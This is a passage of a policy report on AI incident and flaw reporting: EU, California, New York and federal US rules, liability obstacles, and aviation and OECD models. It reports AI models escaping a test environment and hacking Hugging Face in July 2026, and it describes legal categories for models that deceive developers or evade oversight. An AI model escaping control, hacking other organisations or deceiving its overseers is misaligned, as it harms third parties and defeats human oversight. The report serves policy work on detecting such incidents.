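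The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a US bill that would go further towards a central store, with a voluntary reporting programme and a national database under NIST. Its sponsors cite the National Vulnerability Database as a precedent, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*. That database shows the value of a common archive, but NIST's backlog in processing its entries suggests that a new one would need enough staff from the start to match duplicates and fill in missing details.

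## Legal duties, liability and access to reports

Even a well-designed index of AI flaws would contain only what people choose or are required to report. The EU and three US states have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents to a government body. These laws are meant to alert officials to serious events, so companies will probably file few reports, and outsiders will see little of what is reported.

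### Two duties in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to tell the authorities about any "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the term covers harm that a system causes directly or indirectly, in four categories:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
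- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The company has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

The article will probably produce few reports for now. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Once the duties apply, companies will report to different national authorities, which must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident. The Commission could then compare cases from several countries, if the notifications contain enough detail.

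Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission has published a template for these reports. Having one template and one recipient should make it easier for Commission staff to compare developers, but outsiders will benefit only if the Commission publishes some of what it learns.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

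California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, took effect in 2026. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
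- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Only the deception category covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone.

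The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review the developers' reports.

The law specifies four items for the reporting form: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not mention the model's name or version. The office could and should add both, because without them nobody can tell whether two reports concern the same model or whether a fix worked.

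The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. It already takes confidential reports through an online portal, but its page about the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of reports received. The first summary should be the first public evidence of how many reports the duty produces.

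Anonymity will limit how much detail the summaries can include. So few companies train models of this size that a detailed description could identify the developer, but a total alone, such as three incidents, would be nearly useless. The office could publish the number of incidents in each category, and how many repeated an earlier failure, without naming developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risks for years.

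New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act had a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. With a shared definition, officials in the two states could combine their records, provided they can recognise when a developer has reported the same incident to both. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

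### A breach that no state had to hear about

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these events triggered SB 53, California's AI safety law, and that OpenAI disclosed its incident itself. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

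Three companies each had a similar failure within a few weeks. A reporting system should bring such cases together, but officials learned of these because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

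In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed state officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers a range of loss-of-control events. The recommendations arrived in November and are not yet law. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development.

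### Small harms and high thresholds

The proposed changes would make more near-catastrophes reportable, but they would do little to help find the other problems this report covers. The table applies the current duties to several examples, assuming that the system is high-risk under EU law or uses a model large enough to fall under SB 53.

| Event | Reportable under Article 73? | Reportable under SB 53? |
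|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong dose and nobody acts on it | No | No |
| A child goes to hospital after a wrong dose | Yes, if the harm is serious | Probably not |
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects older applicants more often | Yes | No |
| A chatbot overcharges customers by 50 cents on ten million purchases | Doubtful | No |
| Models escape a test and hack another company | Probably not, as they are not yet on the market | No, according to the state |

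A lower threshold would not solve the reporting problem in the hiring tool example. Article 73 covers discrimination, but someone has to find the pattern before there is an incident to report. Authorities can therefore learn about systemic discrimination that a company already knows about, but the duty will not help anyone discover it.

In the overcharging example, the customers' combined loss of $5 million is also too small to meet SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. CalMatters (2025) reports criticism that the law's definition of catastrophic risk omits disinformation and the perpetuation of sexism and racism. These harms, too, often consist of many small effects.

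The thresholds are reasonable, because an emergency office that received a report of every wrong answer from every chatbot could easily miss the one that required it to act that day. But they mean that the legal duties cannot be the main source of data on systemic problems.

### Two bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers have proposed two quite different additions. One is H.R. 9333, the bill described earlier for a voluntary reporting programme and a national database under NIST. Its sponsors introduced it on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee soon passed it as part of a package of AI bills, as announced in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

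The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw almost exactly as Longpre and colleagues do, so a reporter could submit every example in the table. Under the amendment, NIST could build a new database or adapt an existing one, and would have to consider whether software can read the records and exchange them with other systems.

For incidents, the bill would only have NIST bring interested parties together to define security and safety incidents separately, and to assess whether tracking them voluntarily would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years. The bill does not require anyone to submit reports, so the database could receive many flaw reports from security researchers and few from the companies that know how often each flaw occurs.

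Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, H.R. 9477, on 25 June (U.S. Congress, 2026). According to PYMNTS, the bill would require AI companies to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents within seven days, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. PYMNTS also reports that the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the gravest threats. The bill would probably have covered the July breakouts but not the wrong doses.

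### Wider duties and what they would cost

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants a system that does not rely on any one kind of reporter. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written before any US state had passed a law on the subject, CSET proposes three channels with a common minimum of information:

- *Mandatory reporting*: organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
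- *Voluntary reporting*: people and organisations can report incidents that the mandatory rules do not cover.
- *Citizen reporting*: the public, journalists and watchdogs have an easy way to report what they see.

The proposal draws on healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, and on transport, where independent boards investigate the causes of accidents and recommend changes. CSET wants a similar agency for AI. Sidhu and colleagues describe later work by Dixon and Frase towards a mandatory system, and that work also counts near misses as incidents.

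The July breakouts are a good argument for including near misses, because an escape that does little damage can have the same cause as one that does a lot. But a company can report only the near misses it knows about. It can detect a model leaving a test environment, but the pharmacy chain would never learn about the father whose pharmacist stopped him on the phone. Mandatory reporting therefore suits failures inside a company's own systems, while near misses among the public have to be reported through the other two channels.

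The objection to wide duties is that they create too much work. In the earlier example, one faulty update led to 2,400 conversations with a wrong dose in a year. If the developer spent two hours documenting each one, it would need almost three full-time employees, and if an official spent half an hour reading each report, that would take another 1,200 hours. NIST already cannot keep up with software vulnerabilities, which are better defined than AI incidents and usually reported by specialists.

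Counting small failures would take much less work than reporting each one. SB 53 already requires large developers to send summaries of certain risk assessments, by default every three months. A similar quarterly table could list, for each version of a product, the number of conversations, complaints by type, and failures that staff confirmed. Preparing it would take a few days once the company had the software. The conversation counts would make it possible to calculate failure rates, which incident reports alone don't allow. Individual reports would still be necessary for deaths, serious injuries and losses of control.

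Companies could define complaints in ways that made their tables look good, so an authority would need the power to check a sample of their records. That is less work than reading every record, but it requires staff with access to them.

### Why companies avoid written records of harm

A company that knows about a harm may also have a legal reason not to record it. McGregor argued in June 2026 that this is why companies have not contributed to a shared incident database. An injured person has to prove harm to win damages, and an incident report documents it. Courts can order companies to hand over internal records, so a frank account of what went wrong and why could become the plaintiff's best evidence.

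The risk has grown as courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the result. OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability cases. The July breakouts also show that openness can bring legal scrutiny. California's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The investigation may be justified, but a lawyer at another company could conclude it is safer to disclose only what the law requires.

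Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, without describing them as harm. This wording probably offers limited legal protection, because a parent's complaint that a child became ill describes a harm whatever the company calls it. The company can avoid writing its own analysis of the cause, but that analysis is what other engineers most need.

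McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This should make individual products safer, but it doesn't help anyone compare incidents across companies, because each company keeps its evidence to itself. For example, three pharmacy chains could each fix a fault from the same supplier without learning that the others had it too.

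### Starting with security

McGregor recommends that governments first collect AI security incidents and clearly label the data as such. Procedures for sharing security data are decades old, and companies broadly accept that these procedures benefit them. A public record of harms is harder to establish because it can increase the liabilities of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission struggled to win the authority to distribute data on product hazards, and that authority is still contested. McGregor expects governments to add other incidents once they have the capacity.

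Most of the problems described so far involve no security breach. A security database would cover the fake review in the pharmacy example but not the honest one, and it would leave out biased hiring tools, invented legal citations, unfair charges and most deepfakes.

The scope also might not widen later, because an institution's staff, forms and funding tend to fit the first job it takes on. CVE, for example, still covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit, 27 years after it began.

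McGregor is probably right about what governments can achieve soonest, and some data are better than none. But designing the records for both purposes from the start would take very little extra work. The form could include a question about whether an attacker was involved, with "no" and "unknown" as valid answers, even if staff processed only the security cases in the first year. H.R. 9333 would allow this because its definition of a flaw covers safety as well as security, which is partly why McGregor supports the bill.

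### What pilots get in return for reporting

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System persuades people to report their own mistakes by protecting those who do. The space agency NASA runs the system and removes names before anyone else sees a report. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will normally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

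Many of the system's reports describe errors that caused no crash and that only the crew knew about. McGregor wants the same blameless culture for AI, in which people treat the first occurrence of a failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish.

One part of the arrangement, keeping the collection of reports separate from enforcement, would be fairly easy to copy. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they can trust it with reports of their own mistakes. Under SB 53, the attorney general, who enforces the law, can also handle and pass on incident reports. A research institute or non-profit could instead receive voluntary reports and give regulators only the patterns it finds.

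Aviation also protects individuals who report problems, since they often know about a problem before their employer admits it. SB 53 prohibits AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It would usually not protect an engineer who reported that a chatbot gave worse medical advice in Spanish.

Lawsuits are harder to deal with than regulatory penalties, because the FAA can waive its own penalties but this does not stop an injured passenger from suing the airline. AI companies seem to fear lawsuits at least as much as they fear regulators, so a regulator's promise not to penalize them would not be enough. Lawmakers would have to prevent plaintiffs from using the reports in court, and this could deprive injured people of evidence they cannot get elsewhere. For example, a family suing over a chatbot's advice has no access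 to the developer's tests.

A reasonable compromise would protect the report and the analysis written for it, while leaving the original conversations, complaints and test results available to courts. The family could still prove its case, though it would have to work out the cause itself. Protection could also end if the company failed to repair the flaw and someone else was harmed. To enforce that condition, the recipient would have to link repeated incidents to the first one, which it would also have to do to find patterns.

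### Who should collect the reports

The developer of a system, its clients and outsiders can all collect reports about it, but they have different information, powers and interests:

| Collector | What it can see | What it can change | What it may prefer to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations, model versions and total use across its customers | The model, its filters and its instructions | Harm that could lead to lawsuits, or that falls on people who are not customers |
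| Client organisation, such as a hospital or pharmacy chain | What happened to its own patients or customers afterwards | Its settings, its staff's procedures and whether it uses the product at all | Evidence that it chose a bad product or supervised it poorly |
| Regulator | Reports from several companies, and records it can demand | Whatever the law lets it order | Problems outside its mandate |
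| Non-profit or academic group | Reports that people volunteer | Nothing directly, though it can publish or support a lawsuit | Problems that do not interest its members or funders |

A developer that aggregates reports can both count failures and repair them. But its logs do not show what happened after a conversation, and contracts or privacy rules may keep it from reading its clients' conversations at all. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the clients, too, may be unable to monitor everything users enter.

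A hospital is in a better position than most clients to detect an AI's failures, since it has medical records and a professional duty to its patients. It can compare the AI's notes with what the doctor prescribed. But a hospital with only its own patients' records would take a long time to detect a rare failure, and it would not know whether other hospitals had the same one.

Outsiders are the most likely to look for harm that a company would rather not find, and they can compare competing companies. Their weakness is that they lack the usage data needed to turn counts of reports into rates. For example, Mozilla could collect complaints about YouTube's recommendations without YouTube's help, but it could not find out how many recommendations each group of viewers received.

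The best arrangement is probably to have an outside body hold the reports and to require developers to give it usage figures, broken down by product version and, where they know it, by language or region. Clients could add data on outcomes. The body would not need the conversations, which matters because logging them creates a privacy risk. Developers would still run their own reporting channels, since they can act fastest on a fault that one engineer can reproduce.

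### The OECD's common framework

Such a body could combine reports from several collectors only if the collectors recorded the same things. In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which it hopes will become a benchmark across countries and industries. According to McGregor, the framework builds partly on the work of the AI Incident Database and led the standards organisations ETSI and ISO to begin developing incident standards.

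The framework's main advantage is that a regulator, a company and a non-profit can describe an event in the same terms even if their legal duties differ. It uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers any actual harm to health, however minor, but not near misses.

Even when reports use the same terms, their totals aren't comparable if different laws require companies to report different events. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong doses that make 12 children ill in one year, four of them seriously. All 12 illnesses meet the OECD's definition. The company has to report the four serious ones under Article 73 if the chatbot counts as high-risk, but probably none under SB 53. A researcher who compared the official figures would think the chatbot was dangerous only in Europe.

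To prevent this, each record should include the rule, if any, that required the report. An analyst could then compare only the serious cases, or only the voluntary ones. Security and safety specialists will also need some fields of their own, because their priorities and methods differ. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse warned in an article for the OECD that forcing one group's norms on the other slows adoption. A short set of shared fields, covering the product, version, date, harm and reason for reporting, is more likely to be filled in than a long form designed to satisfy everyone.
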